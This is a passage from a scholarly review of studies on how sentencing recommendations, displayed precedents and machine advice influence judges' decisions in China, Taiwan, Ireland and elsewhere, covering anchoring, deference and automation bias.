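The first of two Chinese studies predates the 2018 law. Lin and Ma (2018), in *Sentencing recommendations, anchoring effect and fairness in criminal justice*, analysed 520 sentences from a city they call K City. They found that the prosecutor's recommendation markedly influenced custody terms, fines and probation periods, and they attributed this to anchoring. The influence was weaker when the court changed the offence, the sentencing circumstances changed at trial, or the defendant had a lawyer.

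All three findings are compatible with anchoring, but we would expect the first two even if judges ignored the recommendation. Suppose a prosecutor recommends 12 months for a theft, and the defendant then repays the victim before the trial. If repayment earns a 20 per cent reduction, a judge who works only from the guidelines will give 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 months, which differs from the recommendation because the facts have changed. To detect anchoring, a researcher would need a comparison group of judges who sentenced on the new facts without seeing the old figure. If they gave 9.6 months on average and the judges who had seen "12 months" gave 10.5, the extra 0.9 months would be a sign of anchoring.

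The finding about lawyers is more suggestive. A defence lawyer may propose a second number, and a second number also influenced the law students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment. But lawyers may also point out real errors in the recommendation, and defendants who hire them may already have more arguable cases.

### 32,916 drunk-driving judgments

*Bindingness or Determinacy* (Lin and Li, 2026) used a much larger sample and examined a more specific question, whether recommendations shape sentences because the law tells courts to adopt them or because they are exact. All 32,916 judgments concerned drunk driving, which Chinese law punishes with one to six months' detention and a fine. Cases of one simple offence are easier to compare, but the narrow range of sentences also makes it easy for a prosecutor and a judge to reach the same figure independently.

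Lin and Li found that judges adopted recommendations at an extremely high rate both before and after the new law in 2018. They used an event study, which looks for a change around a known date. If the legal rule were responsible for the high rate, adoption should have risen after 2018, so they conclude that the rule had little to do with it.

This is good evidence that the 2018 clause did not create the habit of agreement, but it does not show that the clause has no effect. A rate already close to 100 per cent has little room to rise. The clause may also keep adoption high now that prosecutors name exact sentences, which judges would otherwise have reason to change more often. The periods before and after 2018 are also not cleanly separate, because the law took its wording from an earlier pilot scheme, and courts in the pilot areas already had instructions to "generally adopt" recommendations.

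Lin and Li then compared general, range and determinate recommendations. They used propensity score matching, which pairs cases that have similar recorded features but received different kinds of recommendation. After matching, the effect on sentences differed significantly between general recommendations and ranges, and between ranges and determinate recommendations. Lin and Li suggest that courts and prosecutors had gradually reached a consensus about the usual sentence for this type of case, and that the exact figure then acted as an anchor. In their view, prosecutors have narrowed judges' discretion by making recommendations more exact.

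The comparison between ranges and exact figures is the most interesting result in the Chinese data, but something other than anchoring could explain it. Prosecutors may recommend an exact sentence in easy cases and a range in hard ones. Matching corrects for this only to the extent that the written judgments record what made a case hard.

An exact recommendation also gives the judge less room under the rule than a range does. A judge who thinks three months is right can give that sentence if the prosecutor recommends two to four months. If the prosecutor recommends exactly two, the judge must either give two or find the figure obviously improper and notify the prosecutor. An exact figure can therefore constrain the sentence even if it doesn't change the judge's opinion. This makes Lin and Li's two hypotheses harder to tell apart after 2018. Comparing ranges with exact figures only in judgments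 from before the rule, and outside the pilot areas, would separate them better.

### How two offices can agree without influence

The consensus that Lin and Li describe could produce high adoption rates without any anchoring. Suppose a prosecutor and a judge independently apply the same guideline to three thefts, and the judge never reads the prosecutor's recommendation. The figures are invented.

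| Case | Baseline | Total reduction | Prosecutor's figure | Judge's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 months | 30% | 7 months | 7 months |
| B | 20 months | 20% | 16 months | 16 months |
| C | 30 months | 40% | 18 months | 18 months |

The adoption rate is 100 per cent, and each additional month recommended goes with one additional month imposed. A researcher who read that slope as the weight judges give to the recommendation would report a weight of 1, when the true weight is 0.

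The two explanations predict different sentences only when the recommendation differs from what the judge would have decided alone. If the prosecutor in case C overlooks a circumstance worth 10 percentage points, he or she recommends 30 × 0.7 = 21 months. A judge who ignores the recommendation still gives 18 months, one who gives it a weight of 0.5 gives 19.5, and one who adopts it gives 21.

Researchers usually try to get round this problem by comparing cases with the same recorded facts. But the prosecutor and the judge both see things that never reach the published judgment, such as how sincere an apology seemed. Suppose that, among cases identical on paper, these unrecorded facts shift the right sentence with variance G, and that prosecutors add errors of their own with variance E. If judges read the unrecorded facts in the same way and give the recommendation a weight of w, the slope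 that a researcher finds will be

w + (1 − w) × G / (G + E).

If G equals E and judges ignore the recommendation completely, the slope is 0.5, the same as the index from the dice experiment. If the true weight w is 0.5, the slope is 0.75. More judgments make the slope more precise, but working out how much of it is w requires knowing G and E, which court records do not contain.

### Forecasts, bargains and deference

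Prosecutors may also match the judge's sentence by predicting it. In *斡旋受贿精准量刑建议数字化的显示偏好理论面相*, Xie, Lü and colleagues (2024), some of them prosecutors from Hangzhou, built a model of prison terms and fines to make recommendations more precise. They used 293 past judgments for a form of bribery in which an official trades on influence over other officials. If recommendations come from such a model, how often judges adopt them partly measures how well the model predicts the court's sentences. Prediction need not be difficult, since Wu found that most Beijing judges stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice.

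Sun, drawing on more than five years of fieldwork, reports that prosecutors often get the trial judge's agreement to a planned recommendation before the suspect signs the plea statement, so they do not have to forecast the sentence. This satisfies the prosecution service, which assesses its staff on how often judges adopt their recommendations. The judge has then influenced the figure recorded in the file as the prosecutor's. Anchoring may still have occurred, since the judge heard a proposed figure during that conversation, perhaps before reading the full file. The judgment would show only that the sentence matched the recommendation.

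Judges' respect for a negotiated agreement is a less convincing explanation, because Sun finds real negotiation between prosecutor and defendant only in a minority of cases, where the defendant has a lawyer and there is some difficulty with the facts or evidence. Most suspects have already confessed during the investigation and have nothing left to bargain with. The duty lawyer usually just witnesses the signature. Chen Ruihua's *论量刑协商机制的实质化* (2025) likewise describes agreement without negotiation, in which the suspect can only accept or refuse the prosecutor's proposal.

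Deference has better support. Sun Hao (2021), in *量刑建议的“高采纳率”误区*, found that whether courts adopted recommendations depended partly on how well the court and the prosecutor's office got along, not only on whether they assessed the case the same way. A judge who defers gives a different sentence because of the recommendation but may still privately prefer another, whereas anchoring changes the judge's own opinion. The defendant serves the same sentence either way, but the remedies differ. Hiding the number until the judge has formed a view might reduce anchoring, but it would do little to stop a judge from deferring to avoid a dispute with the prosecutor.

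The way Chinese courts adopt recommended sentences looks more like independent agreement, prior consultation or deference than like each judge moving partway towards the recommendation. In the laboratory, anchors typically moved the average sentence by a third to a half of the distance between them. If every Chinese judge moved halfway towards the recommendation, many sentences would be close to it without matching it. But nearly all recommendations specify an exact sentence, and courts adopt nearly all of them. Anchoring could still operate at an earlier step, when the judge decides, as the law requires, whether the recommended figure is obviously improper. A judge who starts from the prosecutor's 12 months may find it acceptable, even if the same judge would have chosen nine months without a recommendation.

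### Land values as an outside benchmark

A study from Taiwan comes closer to isolating the effect of a number in real cases. In *Empirical Evidence of Anchoring Effect in Litigations*, Chang, Chen and Lin examined civil suits from 2004 to 2012 in which landowners sought compensation from people who had occupied their land unlawfully. Courts calculate this compensation by multiplying an official land value by an annual yield rate. The parties seldom disputed which land value to use, so judges had discretion almost entirely over the rate. The law capped the rate at 10 per cent, or 8 per cent for farmland, and judges could not award more than the plaintiff had claimed.

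These claims contained little information. In 512 of the 577 observations, the plaintiff asked for a rate without describing the condition of the land. One plaintiff who gave more detail asked for 10 per cent because the plot was near a tourist area, a temple and a market. The judge noted that the plot was also across the road from a cemetery and awarded 5 per cent.

The researchers needed to know how much each plot was really worth to rent. They estimated this from 60,530 land sales and 364 leases, using data that the government began to publish only in August 2012. Dividing the estimated rent by the estimated price gave a market yield rate, r, for each plot. They then subtracted it from both the plaintiff's claimed rate b and the judge's rate R, and estimated

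R − r = γ(b − r) + other factors.

If claims and awards rose together only because some land was more profitable, subtracting r should remove the connection. The researchers also allowed for the legal caps and for unobserved factors that might affect both the claim and the award. They estimated γ at 0.576, so claiming one extra percentage point raised the award by about 0.58 points. If the defendant contested the rate, the award fell by 4.2 points.

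Experience made a large difference. Taiwanese courts assign civil cases to judges at random, and the researchers divided the judges at the median of 865 civil cases decided. γ was 0.918 among the less experienced half and 0.212 among the more experienced half, where it was not statistically significant. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Chang and colleagues conclude that experienced judges do not suffer from anchoring, but their data are too imprecise to support that. The 95 per cent confidence interval for those judges runs from about −0.13 to 0.56, which includes the weights found among German judges.

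Subtracting the market rate, r, from both sides also causes a problem. Rearranging the equation gives R = γb + (1 − γ)r + other factors, so in the model any weight judges do not give to the claim goes to the market rate. But awards had a correlation of only 0.107 with the estimated market rate. A judge who awarded 5 per cent in every case, regardless of the claim, would still appear to follow the claims because the same r is subtracted on both sides. The correlations that Chang and colleagues report imply that a simple regression on such judges would give a slope of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, about the size of their main result.

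Their full model has more controls than a simple regression, so this figure is only a rough guide. They also found that none of the 20 judges with at least five observations always awarded the same rate. But 0.576 is weak evidence of how strongly claims influence awards in general. The estimate of 0.918 for less experienced judges is well above what a fixed habit would produce, so claims probably did influence them. The low figure for experienced judges could mean that they resisted the claims, or that their awards followed the market more closely. The second explanation has some support, because experienced judges' awards moved closer to the market rate once land prices became public while the others' did not, although only 40 observations date from that period.

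*Ask More, Awarded More* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on Taiwanese courts, again found that claims raise awards even without market evidence to support them, and that publishing price information weakens the effect. The abstract does not mention any effect of experience.

Chinese criminal courts have no benchmark comparable to the Taiwanese market rates, which were useful because neither side had them when most of the cases were decided. Chinese prosecutors and judges both know the sentencing guidelines, so subtracting the guideline sentence would not remove the influence of unrecorded facts that both had seen.

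### A design for Chinese courts

To measure how recommendations influence sentences in China, a researcher needs recommendations that vary for reasons unrelated to the crime. Differences between prosecutors could provide this variation. If an office assigns its theft cases by lot, a severe prosecutor and a lenient one will receive similar cases on average. Suppose the severe prosecutor recommends two months more on average, and the defendants in those cases receive 1.5 months more. Each additional recommended month then adds an average of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 months to the sentence. This holds only if the two prosecutors differ in the sentences they recommend and not in how they charge the offence or write up the facts. The estimate would also combine the effects of anchoring, deference and the pressure of Article 201.

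Private estimates could help distinguish between these explanations. A court could ask judges to record a confidential provisional sentence, and randomly assign each judge to do so before or after opening the recommendation. The provisional sentence would have no legal force and the prosecutor would never see it, so judges would have little reason to defer. If the estimates recorded afterwards were closer to the recommendations than those recorded before, the recommendations must have changed what judges thought. The court would have to exclude every case in which the prosecutor had already discussed the figure with the judge.

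Some of that change could be judges reasonably learning from a colleague who knows the file. Researchers could test for this by giving closed cases to judges who had not handled them, so that no defendant's sentence would depend on the result. Each judge would read the same file with a recommendation of either 8 or 12 months, chosen at random. Half the judges would believe that the figure came from the prosecutor, and half would know that it was random, so any effect of the figure on the second group's sentences would be anchoring.

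## How a displayed earlier case shifts a decision

A prosecutor's recommendation gives a judge little more than a number, but an earlier case also has facts, reasons and the name of the court that decided it, any of which may influence the judge. Suppose push software shows the judge in the 8,000-yuan theft a case in which another court gave a similar thief seven months, and the judge then gives seven months too. The other court's reasoning may have convinced the judge, the judge may have wanted to stay in line with another court whatever its reasoning, or the figure of seven months may have acted as an anchor.

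### Persuasion, authority and anchoring

Whether an earlier case persuades a judge depends on the reasons the other court gave. If that court explained why early repayment justified a large reduction, the judge can test the argument against the present facts and accept or reject it. A good argument should have the same effect on the judge regardless of who made it.

An earlier case has authority with a judge because a court decided it. The judge would give the same argument less weight if it came from a student. *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018) lists several respectable motives for following earlier cases, such as fairness to defendants in similar cases and saving time on questions that courts have already settled. It adds a motive specific to China, where judges answer to superiors inside the court and face pressure from political actors outside it. If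 nobody has disturbed an earlier decision, a judge may infer that the result is politically acceptable. *Innovation through Interpretation* (Li, 2017), a dissertation that includes the same research, describes earlier judgments as a form of political communication between courts.

Anchoring depends on a number, such as the sentence imposed in the earlier case. It should affect the judge's decision even if the judge dismisses that case as irrelevant.

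An experimenter could separate the three by changing one feature of the earlier case at a time and seeing how its influence changes:

| Change to the earlier case | Persuasion | Authority | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasons but keep the result | Weaker | Much the same | Much the same |
| Attribute the case to a higher court | Much the same | Stronger | Much the same |
| Alter its facts so that it no longer fits | Weaker | Weaker | Much the same |

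Real judges will not fit the table exactly. A judge may take a higher court's name as a sign that the reasoning is sound, and a number may be a stronger anchor if it seems relevant. To persuade a judge, an earlier case must also give its reasons. Chen and Li observe that Chinese judgments tend to contain little reasoning, so a judge who reads one is unlikely to learn much beyond its facts and outcome. The edited cases in the People's Court Case Database may include more reasoning.

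### One sentence about a case in Henan

In their own experiment, Chen and Li showed judges an earlier case with no reasons. They surveyed judges at 19 courts in ten Chinese regions in July and August 2015 and received 407 completed responses. Every judge read about a woman who had lived for three months with a boyfriend who often assaulted her. She was afraid to leave him and could not bear the abuse, so she stabbed him to death while he slept.

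Chinese law punishes intentional killing with at least ten years in prison, life imprisonment or death, or with three to ten years if the circumstances are relatively minor. A 2015 Supreme People's Court opinion adds that a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser may be eligible for a lighter sentence. The judges had to decide whether this rule applied after only three months of abuse, and then choose a sentence.

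About half of them, selected at random, read one more sentence, from which they learned that a court in Henan Province had recently treated the woman leniently in a similar case, where the couple had lived together for two months. None of the judges worked in Henan, so the court had no authority over them.

| Does the leniency rule apply? | Saw the Henan case | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 161 | 145 |
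| No | 32 | 51 |
| No answer | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 203 | 204 |

Among those who answered, 83 per cent of the judges who saw the Henan case thought the rule applied, compared with 74 per cent of the others. If the case had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.026). If we count the 18 judges who gave no answer as saying no, the gap narrows to 79 against 71 per cent and p rises to just above 0.05. The result is therefore credible but not overwhelming, and the effect is modest. Most judges would have found the rule applicable anyway, and the extra sentence changed the answer of roughly one judge in eleven.

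The Henan case influenced judges who had passed the bar examination but not those who had not. One judge whom Chen and Li later contacted suggested that this was because judges without the qualification firmly believe that cases have no place in interpreting a statute. Many of these judges belong to an older generation, so age or training could also explain the difference.

Chen and Li detected no difference in the sentences that the two groups chose (p = 0.622), but their survey was unlikely to detect one. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who apply the leniency rule give sentences 24 months shorter than judges who don't. If the Henan case leads an extra 9 per cent of judges to apply the rule, the average sentence should fall by only 0.09 × 24 = 2.2 months. If individual sentences have a standard deviation of 36 months, the gap between two groups of 200 judges has a standard error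 of 36 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 3.6 months. A real fall of 2.2 months is smaller than that standard error, so the comparison would probably miss it.

The judges also had no sentence to anchor on, because the text mentioned leniency without giving a term. A judge who opens a pushed case will normally see the exact length of the defendant's sentence.

### Did "two months" change the meaning of "long-term"?

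The Henan text contained one number, the length of the couple's relationship. Chen and Li suggest that this may have anchored the judges' reading of "long-term", since three months seems longer to someone who has just read about two. (Their discussion gives the anchor as three months, but the judges read "two".) They cite an experiment by Feldman, Schurr and Teichman in which students decided how much care a water company had to take of its sewage system. Students set a higher standard after seeing examples that applied the negligence rule to the most expensive precaution than after seeing examples that applied it to the cheapest. Examples can evidently change how people interpret a vague legal term, as well as the size of an award.

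On this view, the two months might have distorted only the judges' sense of a length of time in months, which could explain why their sentences, given in years, did not change. This fits the scale-distortion account of anchoring better than selective accessibility, under which the Henan case should have brought mitigating facts to mind and so shortened sentences too. But the survey could have missed a small reduction, so we can't tell from it which account is right.

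Another explanation requires no bias. A judge who accepts the Henan ruling that two months together is long enough for leniency can conclude by ordinary legal argument that three months is too. Chen and Li credit the legal scholar Christoph Engel with a further possibility, that judges took the Henan case as a plausible reading of an ambiguous rule. Because the rule permits leniency but does not require it, they could accept that reading and still feel too little sympathy for the defendant to reduce the sentence.

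Having the Henan court refuse leniency after two months would help the experiment separate anchoring from authority. The two-month figure would still make three months seem comparatively long, so anchoring would favour leniency, while respect for the court would tend to count against it.

Chen and Li also tested authority in another way, by giving the same case to law students online and analysing 385 responses. They reasoned that if judges' position or professional environment makes them respect other courts' decisions, the Henan case should influence judges more than it influences students. They found no significant difference and concluded that the judges' role was unlikely to explain the main result.

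That conclusion is too strong for the data. The estimated effect in each group has a margin of error of several percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. Students might also defer to courts, perhaps even more readily than judges do. One version of the student survey attributed the information to a criminal law professor at Henan University instead of a court, which could have been a better test. Chen and Li left those answers out of their analysis because they had added that version as a pilot for another study.

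### Three precedents in a war crimes appeal

In *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (2019), Liu, Klöhn and Spamann gave 48 judges from Zhejiang Province a full case file instead of a short paragraph. In the spring of 2016, the judges had up to 50 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an allied army, knowing of its war crimes but not aiming the support at them. The only legal question was whether a person who aids a crime must have "specifically directed" the aid towards it.

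The judges could read both sides' briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment that had convicted the officer, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision. The researchers chose that decision at random from three:

| Earlier decision | Bearing on the appeal | Judges | Reversed the conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Šainović* | Weakly against the officer: specific direction not required, but the facts differed | 21 | 3 (14%) |
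| *Vasiljević* | Weakly for the officer: specific direction required, but the remark was not essential to the ruling | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| *Bešić* | Strongly for the officer: an acquittal on almost identical facts | 10 | 6 (60%) |

*Bešić* was the tribunal's actual acquittal in this case, disguised by changing the names and the army. The difference between *Bešić* and each of the other precedents was statistically significant (p = 0.015 and p = 0.039).

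All three decisions came from the same appeals chamber, so differences in the rank of the court cannot explain the result. Anchoring on a number cannot easily explain it either, because the judges had to choose between affirming and reversing. *Bešić* differed from the other two decisions in how closely it matched the appeal. A close match should make a precedent both more persuasive and more authoritative, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The two weak precedents pointed in opposite directions but produced almost the same reversal rate, which suggests that judges were not simply following whatever appeared on the screen. With so few judges, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the weak precedents' effects.

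The result for *Bešić* comes from ten judges, six of whom reversed, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reversal rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. If one of those six had affirmed instead, the p-value for the comparison with *Šainović* would have risen from 0.015 to 0.074. The researchers had assigned only a fifth of the judges to *Bešić* because they expected nearly all of them to follow it, and they later called that choice a mistake.

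They also varied the defendant, who was either a sympathetic Croat or an unsympathetic Serb. When the defendant was sympathetic, five of six judges reversed after reading *Bešić*, compared with four of 19 after a weak precedent. When the defendant was unsympathetic, the figures were one of four and two of 19. A strong precedent may therefore matter most to judges who already want to acquit, but these groups are far too small to establish that.

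The computer recorded that the judges spent an average of 21.5 minutes on the file, including 2.9 on the precedent and 0.8 on the statute. Around two thirds opened the precedent before the statute. The precedents averaged about 25,000 Chinese characters, too long to read in full in three minutes. The judges spent twice as long on the briefs as on the precedent. In the briefs, the two sides argued over what the precedent meant and linked to its key passages. A judge who opens a recommended case privately has no opposing lawyer to point out where the comparison fails.

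Using foreign law let the researchers swap precedents without arousing suspicion, and only one judge reported any previous knowledge of international criminal law. But judges who don't know an area of law may rely on precedent more than they would in an ordinary theft case. The judges in the study may also have assumed that international courts expect them to follow earlier decisions. Liu and colleagues reply that judges who assumed this would presumably have cited the precedent, and most did not. When they excluded the judges who mentioned it, the differences in reversal rates remained significant. When they instead excluded seven judges whose written reasons ignored the law or the facts, the pattern remained but the evidence weakened, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.18.

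### A larger study with a smaller effect

In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Again, each judge saw an earlier decision that was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant. This time the effect of precedent was barely detectable, which the study's title puts more strongly as "No Precedent Effects".

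The judges also chose a prison sentence after seeing a randomly selected short, medium or long sentence anchor. Spamann and colleagues estimated that the precedent had less effect than either the anchor or the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics, and their data ruled out the precedent having a much larger effect than either. This is the most direct comparison so far between the influence of an earlier case and that of a number. If the result holds for domestic cases, the prison term at the end of a recommended judgment, such as seven months, may influence a judge more than the reasoning before it.

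The difference of more than 40 percentage points in Zhejiang is probably too high, because small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. A modest estimate from so few people would not have reached significance. Chen and Li's estimate of 9 points, from a much larger sample, may be a better guide to how far an earlier case typically shifts Chinese judges, although the case they used came from a court of no special standing and contained no reasons.

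Pooling seven countries could also hide an effect that exists in only one. Suppose that 48 of the 299 judges were Chinese, and that a strong precedent raised their reversal rate by 44 percentage points but had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be (48 / 299) × 44, or about 7 points, which a study of 299 people could easily miss. Liu and colleagues describe their experiment as part of a study of several countries, so the two samples may share some judges. A convincing test would give several hundred Chinese judges a domestic case and assign each judge a strong precedent, a weak one or none. Without a group that sees no precedent, researchers can compare the two precedents but can't measure how much either one changed the judges' decisions.

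### Influence that the judgment does not mention

Only 14 of the 48 judges in Zhejiang (29 per cent) mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. Eight followed it and six declined to. Of the six judges who reversed the conviction after reading *Bešić*, only one referred to it. Others wrote that supplying an ally was a decision of the state, or that an officer could not be expected to defy orders. Judges who read a different precedent rarely reversed the conviction, so *Bešić* probably influenced at least some of the five who did not mention it, although the reasons they gave may have been their real ones.

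Chinese judges had good reason not to mention the earlier case, since court rules at the time forbade them to cite earlier judgments other than Guiding Cases. Judges often left even Guiding Cases unnamed. In a 2014 survey by Stanford University's China Guiding Cases Project, cited by Chen and Li, 57 of 105 judges had considered a Guiding Case when deciding a dispute. None of the 57 had named the case in the judgment, though 25 had quoted or paraphrased it. Since 2015, judges who rely on a Guiding Case have had to identify it.

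*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the reverse pattern among US federal judges who were given the same war crimes appeal. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, though they discussed it in their reasons. The rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, but they did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics in their reasons.

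This contrast may reflect how judges write more than how they decide. The 32 American judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment saw only weak precedents, and weak precedents made no visible difference in Zhejiang either. In both countries, counting citations would have misrepresented what influenced the judges. A researcher who searched Chinese judgments for references to pushed cases could find very few and wrongly conclude the software had no effect.

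The parties are also affected when a judge doesn't disclose the influence of an earlier case. If the judge in the theft case relies on a recommended judgment without naming it, the defence cannot point out that the earlier thief had a previous conviction. Liu and colleagues add that recognising a pattern that judges don't state takes specialised lawyers, which puts poorer litigants at a disadvantage.

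### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

In *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) tested in real courts whether busy judges use whatever case material is easiest to find, which laboratory studies cannot show. When their experiment began in 2019, only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles. The researchers had articles written about another 154, mostly by law students. They paired similar decisions from the same year and area of law, had one person write both articles in each pair, and published half of the articles at random. The 77 decisions whose articles they held back were the control group.

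Decisions with a published article gained an average of 0.064 citations a month, or about three extra citations every four years. Thompson and colleagues first described this as a 39 per cent increase and later revised the figure to 21.8 per cent. Decisions in the published group had received 4.8 per cent fewer citations than the control group before publication and received 17.0 per cent more afterwards, and the revised figure is the change between the two in percentage points.

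Nearly all the increase came from the High Court, which hears cases at first instance and has a heavy workload. The researchers found no measurable effect on the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The difference suggests convenience matters most to judges who are short of time, as many Chinese trial judges are.

Lawyers, rather than the judges themselves, might have found the decisions on Wikipedia and then cited them in court. Thompson and colleagues argue that opposing lawyers would have introduced both helpful and unhelpful decisions, so judges would have followed some and distinguished or rejected others. A judge looking for support would add only favourable citations. Favourable citations rose significantly, by 0.023 a month, while unfavourable ones barely changed.

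This is weaker evidence of direct use than the researchers suggest. Unfavourable citations made up only 2 per cent of the total, so even a large proportional increase would have been hard to detect. The researchers say they can "conclusively reject" an equal effect on the two kinds of citation, but the p-value they report for the difference is 0.07.

The wording of the judgments is better evidence that the articles affected reasoning. Thompson and colleagues measured how closely the language of each judgment resembled the article on the decision it cited, giving more weight to distinctive words. They made the same comparison for the control group, using the unpublished articles. Publishing an article increased the resemblance, and the increase remained after they removed quotations from the cited decisions. Some judges, clerks or lawyers had apparently adopted the students' way of explaining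 a case.

Authority can explain only part of this. The decisions came from Ireland's highest court and deserved weight, but they had the same standing with or without an article. Readers also had no reason to think that the anonymous authors were experts. The articles made some binding decisions easier to find and understand than others. The experiment did not examine whether anyone won or lost a case as a result, and the students worked under academic supervision, so it does not show that the articles led judges into error. Court software can similarly make some cases more available than others, and the court's name on the screen gives those cases added weight.

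### Which case comes first

Search ranking may have contributed to the Wikipedia effect. The new articles were almost always the first result when someone searched Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo for the name of the decision, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a prominent position from that of a plain summary. None of the experiments on judges described here varied the order of cases in a legal search.

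Order could matter a great deal if judges stop reading early. Suppose every judge opens the first case on a list and half of those who read any case go on to the next. Then (1/2)⁴, or one judge in 16, would read the fifth case, even if its similarity score is only a point below the first case's. The 2020 search rules also let judges stop at the first level that yields a match.

A court could measure the effect of order directly by taking two earlier cases with equal similarity scores, one lenient and one severe, and having the software list them in random order. The court could then check which case judges opened and use their sentences to assess whether reading it made a difference. The test would not withhold anything from judges, since they could open both cases either way.

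Under the Shanghai specification, cases scoring below 70 do not appear, which would make another test possible. An earlier case that scores 69 is almost as similar to the pending one as a case that scores 71, but the software shows only the case that scores 71. Researchers could compare theft sentences where a severe earlier case scored just above the cutoff with those where one scored just below it. If the sentences were longer in the first group, the display would be the likely cause, provided that judges had not found the hidden cases through their own searches. The estimate would apply only to borderline matches, and a case at the top of the list might have a much stronger effect.

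## When people follow or reject a machine's advice

A machine's suggestion can improve the decision it influences, so to find automation bias, a researcher has to show that some people would have done better without the machine. Nobody can look up the correct sentence for a crime, so most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers can be checked later, such as reading a medical image or predicting whether a defendant will return to court.

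### Correct decisions that turn wrong

Researchers usually compare decisions made without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. This works best if the same people decide the same cases twice, because the researcher then knows what each person thought before seeing the machine's answer. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone who was right alone switches to the machine's wrong answer.

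In an invented example, judges read 200 theft files and say whether the goods were valuable enough to put each case in a higher sentencing bracket. Some weeks later they read the same files again with a program's answer on the screen.

| Program's answer | Files | Judges right alone | Judges right with advice | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 120 | 150 | 0 | 30 |
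| Wrong | 40 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 168 | 12 | 30 |

The program raised the judges' accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent, so the court is better off with it. But in 30 files the judge was right at first and the program was wrong, and judges gave up the right answer in 12 of them, or 40 per cent. Those 12 errors are only 6 per cent of all 200 decisions. When such errors are a small share of all decisions, it may mean that people resist bad advice, or just that the program seldom gives any.

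An agreement rate does not show either figure, just as the high adoption rate for prosecutors' recommendations did not prove influence. With the advice on screen, the judges gave the program's answer in 172 files (86 per cent), of which it was correct in 150 and wrong in 22. But their unaided answers had already matched the program's in 130 files (65 per cent).

People also change their minds without advice, so a careful researcher would have another group decide the files twice with no program. If 5 of the 30 right answers would have turned wrong anyway, the program caused only 7 of the 12 errors. To test for omission errors, the researcher plants a problem that the program fails to flag, then checks whether people with the program find it less often than people without it.

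### Attention, workload and the cost of checking

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term. A pilot who trusts a false reading usually has other instruments that would reveal it, so the mistake is failing to check them. Skitka and colleagues later distinguished omission errors from commission errors.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias in terms of attention. Someone with several things to do tends to neglect whatever the machine seems to be handling. If a program misreads one file in 50 and a judge needs 20 minutes to check each file, finding one mistake takes an average of 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. If the program misreads only one in 500, it takes about 167 hours. A judge with a heavy caseload will probably stop checking long before that, which can be reasonable,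 depending on how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

Workload cannot fully explain automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues report that most research links the bias to multitasking, but that it also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. A recommended sentence of 8.4 months, given without an explanation, would be hard to verify.

Some studies found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and others found that they relied less. John Lee and Neville Moray found in 1992 that people weigh their trust in the machine against their trust in themselves. Less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer gave a different one. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis of medical studies found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 per cent.

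### Pathologists with an AI

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring in the same experiment, which few studies have done. Their participants were 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI system's prediction and an explanation of it. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

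To count automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38.

Those 38 negative consultations are about 7 per cent of the 560 aided estimates, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that Goddard's review found in other medical fields. But the 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the expert was right at first.

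When the experts switched towards the AI, they lost nine more correct answers than they gained, yet their estimates became more accurate on average. Without a countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with one it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Similarly, a program might bring prison terms closer to the right length on average while making judges worse at a decision with a sharp boundary, such as whether to grant probation.

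The researchers measured anchoring with the weight of advice, the standard measure in studies of how people use advice. If I is someone's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight is (F − I) / (A − I). A judge who goes from 12 months to 10 after seeing a recommendation of 8 gives the advice a weight of (10 − 12) / (8 − 12) = 0.5. This is the same quantity as w in the anchoring experiments, except that the researcher observes the initial estimate instead of inferring it from two groups.

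In a regression on all 560 estimates, the expert's own first estimate received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. A weight of 0.44 is compatible with an automation bias rate of 7 per cent because most shifts do not change the diagnosis. For example, an expert who first says 60 per cent, sees the AI's 40 and settles on 50 has moved halfway to the AI's prediction but kept the same diagnosis.

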